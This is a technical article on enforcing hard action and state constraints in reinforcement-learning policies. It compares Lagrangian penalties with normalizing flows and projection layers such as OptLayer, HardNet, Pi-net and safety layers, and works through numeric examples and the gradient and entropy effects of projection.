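# Normalizing flows and projection layers for building hard constraints and human preferences into a learned policy

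## What it means to build a constraint into a policy

Reinforcement learning trains a controller, or policy, by trial and error. The controller acts, receives a numerical reward, and adjusts itself to increase that reward. This process doesn't enforce limits that the reward leaves out, and real systems have many such limits. Motors overheat above a certain load, a bike-sharing operator owns a fixed number of bikes, and a car must not touch a pedestrian. A *hard constraint* is a condition that every executed action must meet. Breaking a *soft constraint* only lowers the reward, so a policy may break one if it gains more reward than it loses by doing so.

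A common approach handles both constraints and human preferences through the reward, subtracting a penalty when the system breaks a constraint. Projection layers and normalizing flows change the policy itself instead. A projection layer replaces the action a neural network proposes with the closest allowed one. A normalizing flow is an invertible function that can map an unconstrained variable into the set of allowed actions. Designers can combine either method with human preferences, which are people's judgments about which of the permitted behaviours they would rather see. Most experiments so far have been in simulated control and robotics.

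### States, actions and the allowed set

At each time step the system is in a *state* s. For a robot arm, s might hold the joint angles, joint speeds and the target's position. A *policy* is a function, usually a neural network, that takes s and returns an *action* a, or a probability distribution over actions. The environment then produces a *reward* r(s, a) and a new state, according to dynamics that the learner does not know in advance. The *return* is the sum of rewards over time, r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where the discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. Training searches for the policy with the highest expected return.

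Two algorithms for continuous actions, such as torques, appear often in work on constraints. One is deep deterministic policy gradient (DDPG), from *Continuous control with deep reinforcement learning* (Lillicrap, Hunt and colleagues, 2015). DDPG trains a critic network to estimate the expected return Q(s, a) of action a in state s, and an actor network to output an action with as high an estimate as possible. It explores by adding random noise to the actor's output.

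*Soft Actor-Critic* (Haarnoja, Zhou and colleagues, 2018) introduces SAC, an algorithm in which the actor samples actions from a probability distribution. Its objective adds an entropy bonus to the return, where entropy measures how widely the distribution spreads (the "soft" does not refer to soft constraints). Computing this bonus requires the probability density of each sampled action.

Now add the constraints. Brahmanage, Ling and Kumar (2025), in *Leveraging Constraint Violation Signals For Action-Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, write the *allowed set* in state s as

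C(s) = { a : gᵢ(s, a) ≤ 0 for i = 1, …, m, and hⱼ(s, a) = 0 for j = 1, …, n }

and the task becomes to maximise expected return while choosing aₜ from C(sₜ) at every step t. The functions g and h can be any functions of state and action. Brahmanage, Ling and Kumar (2024), in *FlowPG*, an earlier paper by the same group, tested several. For a simulated running robot called Half Cheetah, the sum over six joints of |torque × joint speed| must not exceed 20, so the allowed set tends to shrink as the joints move faster. In a bike-sharing task, the numbers of bikes sent to five stations must add up to exactly 150, which is an equality constraint, with at most 35 at any station.

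The simplest case in their set, and the easiest to think with, is Reacher, a simulated arm with two joints that has to reach a target. The action is a pair (a₁, a₂), one torque per joint, and the constraint is

a₁² + a₂² ≤ 0.05.

In the notation above, m = 1, n = 0 and g(s, a) = a₁² + a₂² − 0.05. The allowed set is a disc centred at zero with radius √0.05 ≈ 0.224, the same in every state. If each torque can range from −1 to 1, the disc covers π × 0.05 / 4, or 3.93%, of the square of possible actions. Brahmanage and colleagues report the same percentage of valid actions for rejection sampling, which draws actions at random and discards those that violate the constraint. A network whose outputs spread evenly over the square would violate it about 96% of the time.

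### Limits on actions, on states and on averages

The disc restricts a single action, which a computer can check before the arm moves. Many safety requirements instead restrict the state, such as the requirement that no part of the arm enter the space where a person stands. Such a *state-wise constraint* must hold at every step, but the policy chooses torques, not positions, so the designer has to work out which torques will keep the next position safe. Brahmanage and colleagues (2025) do this with a small network w, trained on experience from a random policy, that predicts how the action changes the constraint value c. The rule for actions becomes c(s) + w(s)ᵀa ≤ 0. With two torques, a straight line divides the plane of actions into an allowed side and a forbidden side. If w is wrong, the arm can still enter the forbidden space even when a layer enforces this rule perfectly.

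A constrained Markov decision process, the usual framework for safe reinforcement learning, sets a looser kind of limit. Each step carries a cost, and the expected sum of costs over an episode must not exceed a threshold d. *State-wise Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Zhao, He and colleagues, 2023) contrasts this with the state-wise version, in which every transition has to stay under its own limit. *SB-TRPO* (Wagner, Kanwar and Ong, 2025) cites 25 as a threshold in use on Safety Gymnasium, a set of simulated robot tasks with hazards. If each violation costs 1, a policy can comply while committing 25 violations in every episode, or 250 in one episode out of ten and none in the rest. That may be tolerable for battery drain or wear, but hardly for collisions.

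The cumulative framework can, in principle, express a hard constraint. *FISAR* (2020) shows how, by counting 1 for each violation and 0 otherwise and requiring the total to be at most 0. This does not guarantee that the training methods built on the framework ever reach zero.

### Why penalties and multipliers give no guarantee

The simplest method maximises reward minus λ times the violation, for some fixed price λ. Lagrangian methods learn the price during training. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning*, give the standard update for this Lagrange multiplier as

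λ ← λ + α(J_c − d),

where J_c is the policy's expected total cost and α a step size. The price goes up while the policy exceeds the limit and comes down once it complies.

A toy calculation on the disc shows the trouble. Suppose that in some state the reward is b‖a‖, where ‖a‖ = √(a₁² + a₂²) is the size of the action and b is the reward per unit of size. Maximising b‖a‖ − λ(‖a‖² − 0.05) gives ‖a‖ = b/(2λ). For b = 1, the action lies exactly on the edge of the disc when λ ≈ 2.24. A smaller λ violates the constraint, and a larger one makes the action smaller than it needs to be. If λ starts at 1 with α = 1, the arm carries out actions of size 0.50, 0.42, 0.38 and so on, which approach 0.224 from above and all violate the constraint.

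Suppose the arm now visits two states equally often, one with b = 0.5 and one with b = 2, and the same multiplier applies to both. The multiplier settles at about 3.26, where the *average* of ‖a‖² is exactly 0.05 and the update stops. In the first state the arm uses an action of size 0.077, about a third of what the disc allows. In the second it uses an action of size 0.307, well outside the disc. The learning algorithm has converged and the averaged constraint holds, but half of all actions violate the limit.

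Zhang and colleagues describe the same pattern in practice, where a uniform penalty leaves the policy too cautious in safe regions and unsafe in hazardous ones. The natural fix is to give each state its own multiplier, which in a continuous state space means training a network to output λ(s). They find that this makes training less stable, because a correction in one state also affects neighbouring states, and they propose a way to stabilise it. Their convergence proof assumes, among other things, exact function approximation and a return that is concave in the policy, and it covers only the limit of training, not the steps before it.

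The Lagrange multiplier tends to rise too late and then overshoot, because it responds to violations that have already happened. *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods* (2020) traces this to the update rule, which accumulates past violations. The cost and the multiplier then oscillate a quarter of a cycle apart.

Wagner and colleagues tested these methods with a cost limit of 0 on seven Safety Gymnasium tasks, training each method for 20 million steps. PPO-Lagrangian, a widely used multiplier method, finished between 45% and 86% of episodes without a violation, depending on the task. TRPO-Lagrangian, a close relative, finished between 33% and 89%. Part of the reason is that when d = 0 and costs are never negative, the multiplier can never decrease, so the result depends heavily on its starting value. Their own algorithm did better, at 66% to 100%, but they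 still recommend pairing it with safeguards at deployment. Most of these tasks involve hazards that a robot has to detect with its sensors, which is much harder than learning to stay inside a fixed disc, so the percentages probably overstate the problem for simple limits on actions. Even a much higher observed percentage would not guarantee that the policy satisfies the constraint at the next step.

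Zhao and colleagues distinguish safety after convergence from safety during training, and classify soft penalties as providing only the first. For a physical robot, safety during training is often what matters. *Benchmarking Actor-Critic Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms for Robotics Control with Action Constraints* (Kasaura, Miura and colleagues, 2023) defines the problem as one where actions must satisfy the constraints throughout training, which excludes any method that has to violate a constraint to learn it.

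### Normalizing flows and the change-of-variables formula

A *normalizing flow* is an invertible, differentiable map f that turns samples from a simple distribution into samples from a more complicated one whose density can be computed exactly. The density comes from one formula, which is easiest to see in one dimension.

Let z be a random number with density p(z), and let a = f(z) with f strictly increasing. Take a thin slice of width dz around z. The map stretches or squeezes it into a slice of width f′(z)dz around a. Since f is invertible, nothing else lands in that slice, and the probability inside stays the same:

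q(a) · f′(z) dz = p(z) dz, and so q(a) = p(z) / |f′(z)|.

(The absolute value covers decreasing maps.) Where f squeezes, density goes up; where it stretches, density goes down.

Let z follow a standard Gaussian and let f be the hyperbolic tangent, tanh, whose values lie strictly between −1 and 1. At z = 1 the Gaussian density is 0.242. The map gives a = tanh(1) = 0.762, and its slope there is 1 − 0.762² = 0.420, so the density at a = 0.762 is 0.242 / 0.420 = 0.576. At z = 0 the slope is 1, so the density at a = 0 remains 0.399. The original distribution peaked at zero, but the new one is denser at 0.762 because tanh compresses the Gaussian's tails into the narrow regions near the ends of the interval.

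In several dimensions, the determinant of the Jacobian (the matrix of partial derivatives of f) replaces the slope. For several maps in a row, one subtracts the logarithm of each map's determinant from the log-density.

### Soft actor-critic already contains a flow

Nearly every continuous-control task limits each action coordinate to an interval, which makes the allowed set a box. A Gaussian has no such limits, so Haarnoja and colleagues draw a Gaussian sample u and execute a = tanh(u), coordinate by coordinate. The Jacobian is diagonal, and the log-density comes out as

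log π(a|s) = log μ(u|s) − Σᵢ log(1 − tanh²(uᵢ)),

where μ is the Gaussian's density. This is the formula of the one-dimensional example, summed over coordinates. Rietz, Schaffernicht and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Interpretable Reinforcement Learning with Constrained Normalizing Flow Policies*, draw the conclusion outright: unmodified SAC applies a one-step normalizing flow. It also has a guarantee of the kind that penalties lack. No setting of the network's weights can produce an action outside the box, so the limit holds from the first step of training, before the policy has learned anything.

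Tanh cannot follow a different shape, such as the disc or the example Kasaura and colleagues give, an upper bound on a weighted sum of the coordinates. Rescaling the tanh outputs to the largest square that fits inside the disc, with half-width 0.158, makes every action legal. However, that square covers only 64% of the disc and excludes actions such as (0.22, 0), which uses one joint at nearly full strength. The smallest square around the disc, with half-width 0.224, includes every legal action, but 21% of its area is corners outside the disc, which contain illegal actions such as (0.2, 0.2). *Accuracy* is the share of a flow's outputs that the constraint allows, and *coverage* is the share of allowed actions that the flow can produce. The small square has full accuracy and 64% coverage, while the large one has full coverage and, if its outputs spread evenly, 79% accuracy.

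Rietz and colleagues point out that the change-of-variables formula works with any invertible function, not just tanh, so a designer can look for one whose range is exactly the disc.

### Mapping into the set, or correcting onto it

Brahmanage and colleagues distinguish two ways of attaching a constraint to a policy network. In the mapping architecture, the network outputs a *latent action*, a point in a simple space such as a square, and a function f turns it into the executed action, a = f(latent action, s), so the network itself never outputs a forbidden action. In the correcting architecture, the network outputs a *proposed action* in ordinary torque units, and a last layer corrects it if it breaks the constraint. On the disc, a proposal of (0.3, 0.4) has size 0.5, which is too large, so the layer shrinks it to (0.134, 0.179), the closest legal point. A proposal of (0.1, 0.1) is already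 legal, so the layer leaves it unchanged.

The difference affects learning as well as safety. The correcting layer sends many proposals to the same point on the edge of the allowed set, so it is not invertible and the density formula does not apply to it. A mapping keeps the formula but requires finding a suitable map. If that map is a trained network, it may occasionally miss the set, so Brahmanage and colleagues add a projection after their flow. Such a system has two violation rates, one before correction and one after, and a low rate after correction can hide a high rate before it.

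What each of these designs guarantees depends on certain assumptions. Even the disc constraint requires that the layer compute its result correctly and that 0.05 be the right limit for these motors. The Half Cheetah limit depends on joint speeds, so a faulty speed sensor makes the layer enforce the wrong set of actions. A limit that varies with the state could also leave no allowed action in some states. For state-wise constraints, the guarantee is only as good as the model that translated positions into torques. An arm that stays within the disc at every step can still hit someone standing next to it, because the disc limits effort, not position.

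## Projection layers that move an action to the nearest allowed one

A projection layer solves a small optimisation problem each time the policy acts. Given the state s and the network's proposed action u, it finds the action a that

minimises ‖a − u‖² over all a in C(s).

If u already lies in C(s), the answer is u itself. Otherwise the answer lies on the edge of the allowed set.

Most projection layers require C(s) to be *convex*, which means that the straight segment between any two points of the set stays inside the set. Discs, boxes and the region on one side of a straight line are all convex, and so is any overlap of convex sets. Convexity makes the closest point unique. Suppose two allowed actions a₁ and a₂ tied for closest, both at distance d from u. Their midpoint m would also lie in the set, and a little algebra gives ‖m − u‖² = d² − ‖a₁ − a₂‖²/4. That is less than d², so the midpoint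 would be closer than either. (A closest point exists in the first place as long as the set is not empty and includes its own boundary.)

The closest allowed action is the one at the smallest Euclidean distance, regardless of its reward. That distance depends on units, so if one coordinate of the action is a torque and another is a gripper speed, the choice of units affects which one the layer changes more.

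### Closed forms for a line and a disc

The projection has a closed form for the linear rule that stands in for a state-wise constraint, c + wᵀa ≤ 0. If u breaks this rule, the closest allowed action lies on the line c + wᵀa = 0. The shortest path to a line meets it at a right angle, which here means moving along w, so a = u − λw for some λ > 0. Substituting this into the equation of the line gives c + wᵀu − λ‖w‖² = 0, and so λ = (c + wᵀu)/‖w‖². If u obeys the rule, λ should be zero. A maximum covers both cases:

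a = u − max(0, (c + wᵀu)/‖w‖²) w.

Take c = −0.2, w = (1, 0.5) and u = (0.6, 0.4). Then c + wᵀu = −0.2 + 0.6 + 0.2 = 0.6, which is positive, so the proposal breaks the rule. Since ‖w‖² = 1.25, λ = 0.48 and a = (0.6 − 0.48, 0.4 − 0.24) = (0.12, 0.16). For this action, c + wᵀa = −0.2 + 0.12 + 0.08 = 0, so it lies on the line.

Projection onto the disc from the Reacher task has a closed form too, because the closest point of the disc lies on the ray from its centre to the proposal. The proposal (0.6, 0.8) has length 1, so the layer multiplies it by the radius, 0.2236, and returns (0.134, 0.179). The layer returns the same point for (0.3, 0.4), and mapping different proposals to the same action causes trouble for learning.

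### From hand-written limits to learned ones

In *OptLayer*, Pham, De Magistris and Tachibana (2017) built a projection layer for a six-joint industrial arm. The action is the change in the six joint angles over the next 0.1 seconds, and every limit becomes a linear inequality on that change. Speed limits bound the change directly, while position limits bound it by how far each joint can still move. Expressing torque limits this way requires the arm's equations of motion, which make torque a linear function of the action. Upper and lower limits on position, speed and torque for six joints give 36 constraints.

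Another 20 constraints prevent collisions. When part of the arm comes within a set distance of an obstacle, a constraint limits how fast the gap between them can close. This limit falls linearly to zero as the gap shrinks to a chosen safety distance, and below that distance the gap must grow.

Minimising a squared distance under linear inequalities is a *quadratic program*, which generally has no closed-form solution. Pham and colleagues used an interior-point method, which approaches the answer by solving a series of linear systems. They fixed the number of iterations at ten, although about five were usually enough, and the layer added 4 ms to a time step of 60 ms. In simulation, the arm never collided during 7,000 training episodes, while an arm that relied on a collision penalty did not learn to avoid the obstacle reliably. In a modest test on real hardware, a physical arm then trained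 for six hours next to a stationary cake and avoided touching it from the first step of training.

Pham and colleagues had to write these constraints from the robot's specifications and from simplified shapes of its links. Dalal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018), in *Safe Exploration in Continuous Action Spaces*, learned them from data instead. Their safety layer monitors a measured quantity c, such as a temperature or the distance past a boundary, and models its next value as

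c(s′) ≈ c(s) + w(s)ᵀa,

where s′ is the next state and a small network computes w from s. Brahmanage and colleagues' rule for state-wise constraints has the same form. The effect of the state on w can be as curved as the network permits, but the effect of the action is a straight line, which is what makes the closed form available. Training chooses the network's weights to minimise

Σ (c(s′) − c(s) − w(s)ᵀa)²

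over recorded transitions (s, a, s′). Dalal and colleagues recorded 1,000 episodes of random actions per task, and a network with ten hidden neurons was enough. Because each transition covers a single step, the designer doesn't need to know which policy produced the data. The actions do have to be varied, though. When Dalal and colleagues repeated one random action throughout each episode, the model fitted its data more accurately, but the safety layer worked less well.

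With several constraints, the layer computes λ for each one separately and applies only the correction with the largest λ. This gives the true projection if at most one constraint is *active*, meaning that it restricts the action. Dalal and colleagues argue that this is reasonable for a moving object, which usually has only one nearest wall.

The layer can fail when an action violates more than one constraint, because it applies only the correction with the largest λ. Suppose the worked example has a second rule, a₂ ≤ 0.1. The two values of λ are 0.48 and 0.3, so the layer applies the first correction and returns (0.12, 0.16), which breaks the second rule. The closest action that satisfies both rules is (0.15, 0.1), where their boundaries meet. Dalal and colleagues mention two remedies. One is to try every combination of active constraints, which is practical when only a few can be active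 together. The other is to learn a single model that covers several constraints, such as the distance to the nearest wall.

The layer was tested on four simulated tasks, two with a ball that chases a target and two with a spaceship that flies between walls. DDPG with the layer never violated a constraint in any of ten training runs per task. DDPG with a penalty near the walls often violated constraints, at all six penalty distances tested. The lack of violations with the layer is partly due to a safety margin, as well as to the projection. The spaceship has momentum that one action can't cancel, so the layer starts correcting 0.05 before the wall, in a corridor of width 1. The result also depends on w being accurate.

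### HardNet: one formula for several linear constraints

Min and Azizan (2024), in *Hard-Constrained Neural Networks with Universal Approximation Guarantees*, give a closed form that copes with corners. Their layer, HardNet, handles constraints Aa ≤ b, where each row of the matrix A is one constraint and both A and b may change with the input. It returns

a = u − Aᵀ(AAᵀ)⁻¹ max(0, Au − b).

The maximum picks out the amounts by which u exceeds the limits. The matrix in front converts these excesses into a correction that removes them exactly and leaves the values of all other constraints unchanged. With a single row, this is the formula derived above. In the corner example, it correctly returns (0.15, 0.1). For linear equalities, the network outputs some of the coordinates and HardNet computes the rest.

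The output satisfies every constraint exactly, apart from rounding error, and the layer needs no iterations. However, the output is not always the closest allowed action. For example, under the same two rules, the proposal (0.6, 0) breaks the first rule and satisfies the second. HardNet keeps a₂ fixed and returns (0.2, 0), at a distance of 0.4, while the closest allowed action is (0.28, −0.16), at a distance of 0.36. Min and Azizan call HardNet's step a parallel projection because the action moves parallel to the boundaries of the constraints it already satisfies. They also prove that a network with this layer can still approximate any function that obeys the constraints, so the layer doesn't rule out good policies.

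The more serious restriction is on the number of constraints. AAᵀ is invertible only if the rows of A are linearly independent, so there can be no more constraints than action coordinates. An action consisting of two torques, for example, can have at most two constraints. The arm in *OptLayer* has 36 joint limits but only six coordinates. When there are more constraints than coordinates, Min and Azizan use a general solver instead.

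The formula is fast where it applies. In one benchmark, a network must output good solutions to an optimisation problem with 100 variables, 50 equalities and 50 inequalities. HardNet took 26 ms for the test set, compared with 989 ms for a conventional solver. A plain network with no projection layer took 6 ms but violated the constraints. HardNet's solutions were worse on average than the solver's, with an objective value of −13.8 against −14.3 (lower is better).

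On a simulated wheeled robot that has to steer around two obstacles, HardNet took 3.2 ms, compared with 0.5 ms for the plain network, and never violated the constraint. A network trained with penalties reached a lower (better) objective value, 480 against HardNet's 519, but did so by breaking the constraint.

### Πnet: splitting a set into two easy ones

*Πnet* (Grontas, Terpin and colleagues, 2025) covers a much larger family of convex sets. Its layer accepts any number of linear equalities and inequalities, as well as boxes, discs, ellipsoids and intersections of these. It represents a complicated set as the intersection of two simpler ones that are each easy to project onto.

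In the bike-sharing task, for example, the allocations to five stations must total 150, and none may exceed 35. The layer projects onto the set of allocations that total 150 by adding the same amount to every station. It projects onto the set that respects the limit by reducing anything above 35 to 35. Πnet alternates between these projections using the Douglas–Rachford algorithm, which carries earlier corrections forward and keeps pulling the result towards the original proposal. Without that pull, the iterations could end at an allowed allocation that is not the closest one.

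Suppose the network proposes (50, 40, 30, 20, 10), which has the right total but sends too many bikes to two stations. With simple settings (a scaling parameter of 0.5, a relaxation parameter of 1 and the proposal as the starting point), the iterates after the first are

(39, 39, 34, 24, 14),
(36.6, 36.6, 35.6, 25.6, 15.6),
(35.76, 35.76, 35.76, 26.36, 16.36),

and they converge to (35, 35, 35, 27.5, 17.5), the closest allowed allocation if bikes are divisible. Every iterate adds up to exactly 150. The limit of 35 is another matter, since the excess shrinks by 40% per iteration and never quite reaches zero. After 20 iterations it is about 0.0002 of a bike.

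In general, Πnet satisfies equalities at every iteration, but it satisfies inequalities only up to a tolerance that depends on the number of iterations. For more complicated inequalities, the layer adds variables so that the linear relations go into one set and the limits into the other. Grontas and colleagues prove convergence if the allowed set has some interior room. In their tests, they accept violations of up to 0.001, and Πnet stays well below that.

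They measured speed on a high-end graphics card, using a benchmark like Min and Azizan's. The small problems have 100 variables, 50 equalities and 50 inequalities, and the large ones have ten times as many of each. The table gives median times. JAXopt is a general-purpose solver that replaces Πnet's layer behind the same kind of network, and IPOPT is a conventional solver that computes each solution from scratch.

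| | One small problem | 1,024 small problems | One large problem | 1,024 large problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Πnet | 5.6 ms | 13 ms | 6.3 ms | 0.28 s |
| JAXopt | 13 ms | 0.14 s | 58 ms | 19 s |
| IPOPT | 33 ms | 42 s | 10 s | 3 hours |

Πnet's speed advantage is mostly in large batches, which matter for training. A running robot needs one small projection at a time, and a conventional solver can be faster at that. On the small convex problems in the same paper, OSQP, a conventional quadratic-program solver, took 0.6 ms to solve a single problem when it could reuse earlier calculations, while Πnet took 5.5 ms. Projecting onto a set of linear constraints is itself a convex quadratic program, so a conventional solver may well be the better choice for a single arm.

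### A fixed-depth layer for ellipsoids

Both Πnet and OptLayer's interior-point solver can return an action slightly outside the set if they stop too soon. The layer in *Enforcing Ellipsoidal Constraints in Neural Networks with a Polynomial Safety Layer* (Findeisen, Hirt and colleagues, November 2026) avoids this by starting inside the set and never leaving it. It handles only ellipsoids {a : g(a) ≤ 1} with g(a) = (a − v)ᵀM(a − v), where v is the centre and the matrix M sets the shape.

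The layer begins at v and passes through a fixed number of blocks. Each block takes one gradient step to reduce

½‖a − u‖² + (m/k) g(a)ᵏ.

The first term pulls the action towards the proposal u. The second pushes it back from the edge with weight m. The exponent k increases by one with each block. Since g is below 1 inside the ellipsoid, a higher power weakens the push there, so later blocks can move the action closer to the edge. The paper's main theorem gives the minimum m and maximum step length needed to keep every block's output in the ellipsoid for any proposal from the network. It also gives an upper bound on the distance to the exact projection, and the layer can compute this bound without finding the projection itself.

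On the disc, v = 0 and M is 20 times the identity matrix. For the proposal (0.6, 0.8), the theorem's smallest weight is m = 0.087 and its longest first step is 0.2236. The push is zero at the centre, so the first block moves to 0.2236 × (0.6, 0.8) = (0.134, 0.179), which is the exact answer. The first block also reaches the exact answer for any sphere.

Elongated ellipsoids take longer. Findeisen and colleagues tested the layer on a simulated drone that flies through mazes, where the allowed accelerations form an ellipse. Across about 740 forbidden proposals, going from one block to ten cut the average distance to the exact projection from 1.4 to 0.1 m/s². Most of those proposals were just outside the ellipse, at a median of 1.02 times the distance to the edge. For proposals at 1.5 times that distance, the error was still falling slowly after 100 blocks. The action remains safe, but it may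 be more conservative than necessary. One version used fixed coefficients that covered the policy's full output range, and its actions were so conservative that every flight ran out of time.

The whole policy, including the layer, took 22 microseconds per command on a laptop processor. A controller that replans 35 steps ahead took 800 microseconds, though it does more work. An earlier version of the policy fits on a small microcontroller, in about 36 KiB of flash memory. When the policy was untrained, every flight hit a wall without the layer, and adding the layer prevented these collisions but didn't get any flight to the goal.

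### When the allowed set is not convex

Suppose a motor stalls at low torque, so the allowed torques run from −1 to −0.2 and from 0.2 to 1. A proposal of 0 has two closest allowed torques, −0.2 and 0.2. Proposals of −0.01 and 0.01 are almost identical, but the layer sends them to opposite ends of the gap. The same problem arises when a car has to pass an obstacle on the left or the right. Solvers that improve an action step by step may also stop at an allowed action that is closer to the proposal than its neighbours but not the closest overall. Dalal and colleagues give this as one reason for keeping their model linear in the action.

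*HardNet++* (Goertzen, Alim et al., 2026) extends HardNet to curved constraints, including non-convex ones. At each iteration, the layer replaces the constraints with linear approximations at the current point and takes a HardNet-style step. Undamped steps can stall because HardNet moves parallel to the boundaries of satisfied constraints and may never approach a curved boundary elsewhere. HardNet++ adds a damping term, which loosens the restriction to parallel movement and shortens the steps.

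Damping helps in the motor example too. The constraint, written as 0.04 − a² ≤ 0, has slope −2a. From a = 0.01, an undamped step lands at about 2.0, well outside the motor's range. At a = 0, the slope is zero, so neither a damped nor an undamped step changes the action, even though it is forbidden.

The convergence proof for HardNet++ excludes this case. It assumes that an allowed point exists and that the slope of the total violation is never zero while any violation remains. Under these and some smoothness conditions, the violation shrinks by at least a fixed factor per iteration, so enough iterations bring it below any tolerance. The proof doesn't show that the result is the closest allowed point.

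Homeomorphic projection, a different approach that *DiffSlack* (2026) summarises, trains an invertible network to map the allowed set to a ball. It then searches along the ball's radius to bring a forbidden output back into the allowed set.

### When the allowed set is empty

All the guarantees above assume that C(s) contains at least one action. The earlier linear rule, with w = (1, 0.5) and torques between −1 and 1, can violate this assumption. If the arm were already deep in a forbidden region, c might be 2. An action can subtract at most 1.5 from c, so no action would satisfy the rule.

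The closed form still returns an answer, with no indication that anything is wrong. For u = (0.6, 0.4) it gives (−1.64, −0.72), which is outside the motors' range. Clipping it to that range gives (−1, −0.72), which breaks the rule by 0.64, while (−1, −1) would break it by only 0.5.

Layers built on quadratic programs run into a different problem. As *A Hybrid Learning-to-Optimize Framework for Mixed-Integer Quadratic Programming* (2025) points out, the standard ways of differentiating through such a program assume that it has a solution. A common remedy is a *slack variable* t ≥ 0, which measures how far the action may break the rule, at a price ρ per unit:

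minimise ½‖a − u‖² + ρt, subject to c + wᵀa ≤ t.

If an allowed action exists and the penalty weight ρ is large enough, the program returns the same action as before. In the first worked example, any ρ of at least 0.48 still gives (0.12, 0.16). If no allowed action exists and ρ is large, the program returns an action that breaks the rule by as little as possible. The 2025 framework includes a proof of the first property for its own relaxed problem. *Learning to Solve Mixed-Integer Nonlinear Programming with Neural Networks* (2026) uses a related program with slack variables and shows that this program always has exactly one solution.

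The slack t makes the hard constraint soft in exactly the states where it can't be met. This is probably the best a single layer can do, but the designer should at least record when t is above zero. Dalal and colleagues describe industrial systems in which a cautious backup controller takes over near the operating limits, and a positive t could trigger that switch. It is better to keep the system out of these states, which requires looking more than one step ahead.

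### When the solver stops early

A controller has to produce each action by a deadline, so an iterative projection layer needs a limit on its iterations. The projection in *Self-Supervised Path Planning in Unstructured Environments via Global-Guided Differentiable Hard Constraint Projection* (2026) runs until the violation falls below a tolerance or the number of steps reaches a cap. The cap limits the run time, but if the layer reaches it before meeting the tolerance, the output may still violate the constraint.

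The effect of stopping early depends on the method. HardNet uses a closed form, so it has no iterations to stop. The polynomial layer's output still satisfies the constraint but is farther from the proposed action, while Πnet's output satisfies the inequalities somewhat less accurately. Grontas and colleagues trained a network with 50 iterations per projection and then varied the number at test time. Using fewer iterations increased the violations but barely changed solution quality, until the count became as low as two and the output was no longer close to the projection. They also found that rescaling the constraints beforehand makes a large difference. On the large problems, their automatic tuning chose 350 iterations without rescaling and 50 with it.

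If the tolerance is known, a designer can tighten the limit to allow for it. For the disc, enforcing a₁² + a₂² ≤ 0.049 with a tolerance of 0.001 keeps every action within the true limit of 0.05 and removes 2% of the disc's area. This works only if the solver reaches its tolerance, which a fixed number of iterations doesn't ensure. The layer can check the action with little computation by evaluating the constraint once more before execution.

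## What projection does to learning

A projection layer maps many proposals to the same executed action, as it did with (0.3, 0.4) and (0.6, 0.8) on the disc. Both proposals then produce the same arm movement and reward, so the recorded experience doesn't show that the first was much closer to being allowed. *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection* (Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues, 2025) calls this *action aliasing*. It makes the network that produces the proposals harder to train, but every executed action is still guaranteed to be allowed.

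### Which proposals share an executed action

For a convex set, the proposals that end up at a boundary point b are the points b + n, where n belongs to the *normal cone* at b:

N(b) = { n : nᵀ(a − b) ≤ 0 for every allowed action a }.

This means n is at an angle of at least 90° to every direction from b into the set. On a smooth boundary, such as the edge of the disc, the normal cone is a single ray pointing straight out.

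The normal cone is wider at a corner. If both coordinates must lie between −1 and 1, the normal cone at the corner (1, 1) contains every vector n with no negative coordinate. Every proposal whose coordinates are both at least 1 therefore projects to (1, 1), including (2, 3), (1.1, 1.1) and (50, 1).

*Escaping from Zero Gradient* (Lin, Hung and colleagues, 2021) was the first paper to discuss the zero-gradient problem for reinforcement learning with action constraints, and it gives the smallest example. If a single action must not be negative, the projection maps a proposed action u to max(0, u), so every negative proposal becomes 0.

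### What is left of the gradient

DDPG improves its actor by following the slope of the critic's estimate Q(s, a). If the actor ends in a projection P, the chain rule gives the slope with respect to the proposal u as

J(u)ᵀ ∇ₐQ(s, a), evaluated at a = P(u),

where J is the Jacobian of the projection. For a proposal inside the allowed set, J is the identity matrix I and changes nothing. Outside a disc of radius r, the projection is P(u) = ru/‖u‖, and differentiating it gives

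J = (r/‖u‖)(I − uuᵀ/‖u‖²).

When u lies outside a ball of radius r centered at the origin, the Jacobian of the projection onto the ball is (r/‖u‖)(I − uuᵀ/‖u‖²). Multiplying this matrix by u gives zero, so the radial part of the gradient disappears. The part at right angles to u remains but shrinks by the factor r/‖u‖. With r = 0.22 and u = (0.6, 0.8), which has length 1, that factor is 0.22.

Suppose the best action is (0.1, 0) and the critic's estimate is Q = −‖a − (0.1, 0)‖². Starting from the proposal (0.6, 0.8), gradient ascent in small steps rotates the proposal around a circle of radius 1 until it reaches (1, 0). The executed action is then (0.224, 0). The critic's gradient there is (−0.247, 0). It points at the best action, but J removes all of it because it is purely radial. Training therefore stops with a torque more than twice the best value.

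When an action projects to the corner of a box, no gradient passes back through the projection. A small change to either coordinate of (2, 3) still gives (1, 1), so every entry of the Jacobian J is zero, no matter how much better another action would be. With linear constraints, each independent constraint that holds the action in place generally removes one more direction from the gradient. *Leveraging Analytic Gradients in Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025) derives the rank of the Jacobian from the optimality conditions of the quadratic program.

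Lin and colleagues measured the effect in the bike-sharing task with five stations, using DDPG with OptLayer. The gradient with respect to the executed action was never zero, but the gradient with respect to the proposed action was close to zero most of the time. The layer was therefore removing the learning signal, and the policy barely improved. They expect the problem to be worst early in training, when an untrained network's proposals are likely to be far from the allowed set.

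### Random policies and the pile-up on the boundary

When a policy samples its proposals from a distribution, as in SAC, projection moves all the probability outside the allowed set onto the set's boundary. For example, if a single torque must lie between −1 and 1 and the proposals follow a standard Gaussian, about 68% of them are allowed and stay unchanged. The other 32% land on exactly −1 or 1, half on each. On the disc, if each coordinate of the proposal has mean 0 and standard deviation 0.2, about 54% of the executed actions lie on the boundary circle, which has no area.

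A finite density can't describe an endpoint that holds positive probability. If the endpoint had a small width w and held probability p, the density there would be p/w, which grows without limit as w shrinks. The endpoint's contribution to the entropy would be −p log(p/w), which goes to minus infinity. The entropy that SAC is supposed to reward is therefore minus infinity, even though the executed actions may look varied.

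Kasaura and colleagues found a way to calculate entropy for a policy that uses α-projection, which moves a forbidden proposal towards a fixed point inside the allowed set until it reaches the boundary. They compute one density for the interior and another for the boundary, then add the two entropies, although the relative weight of the two is arbitrary. They doubt that this method can work for closest-point projection, because that can send a whole region of proposals to a single corner.

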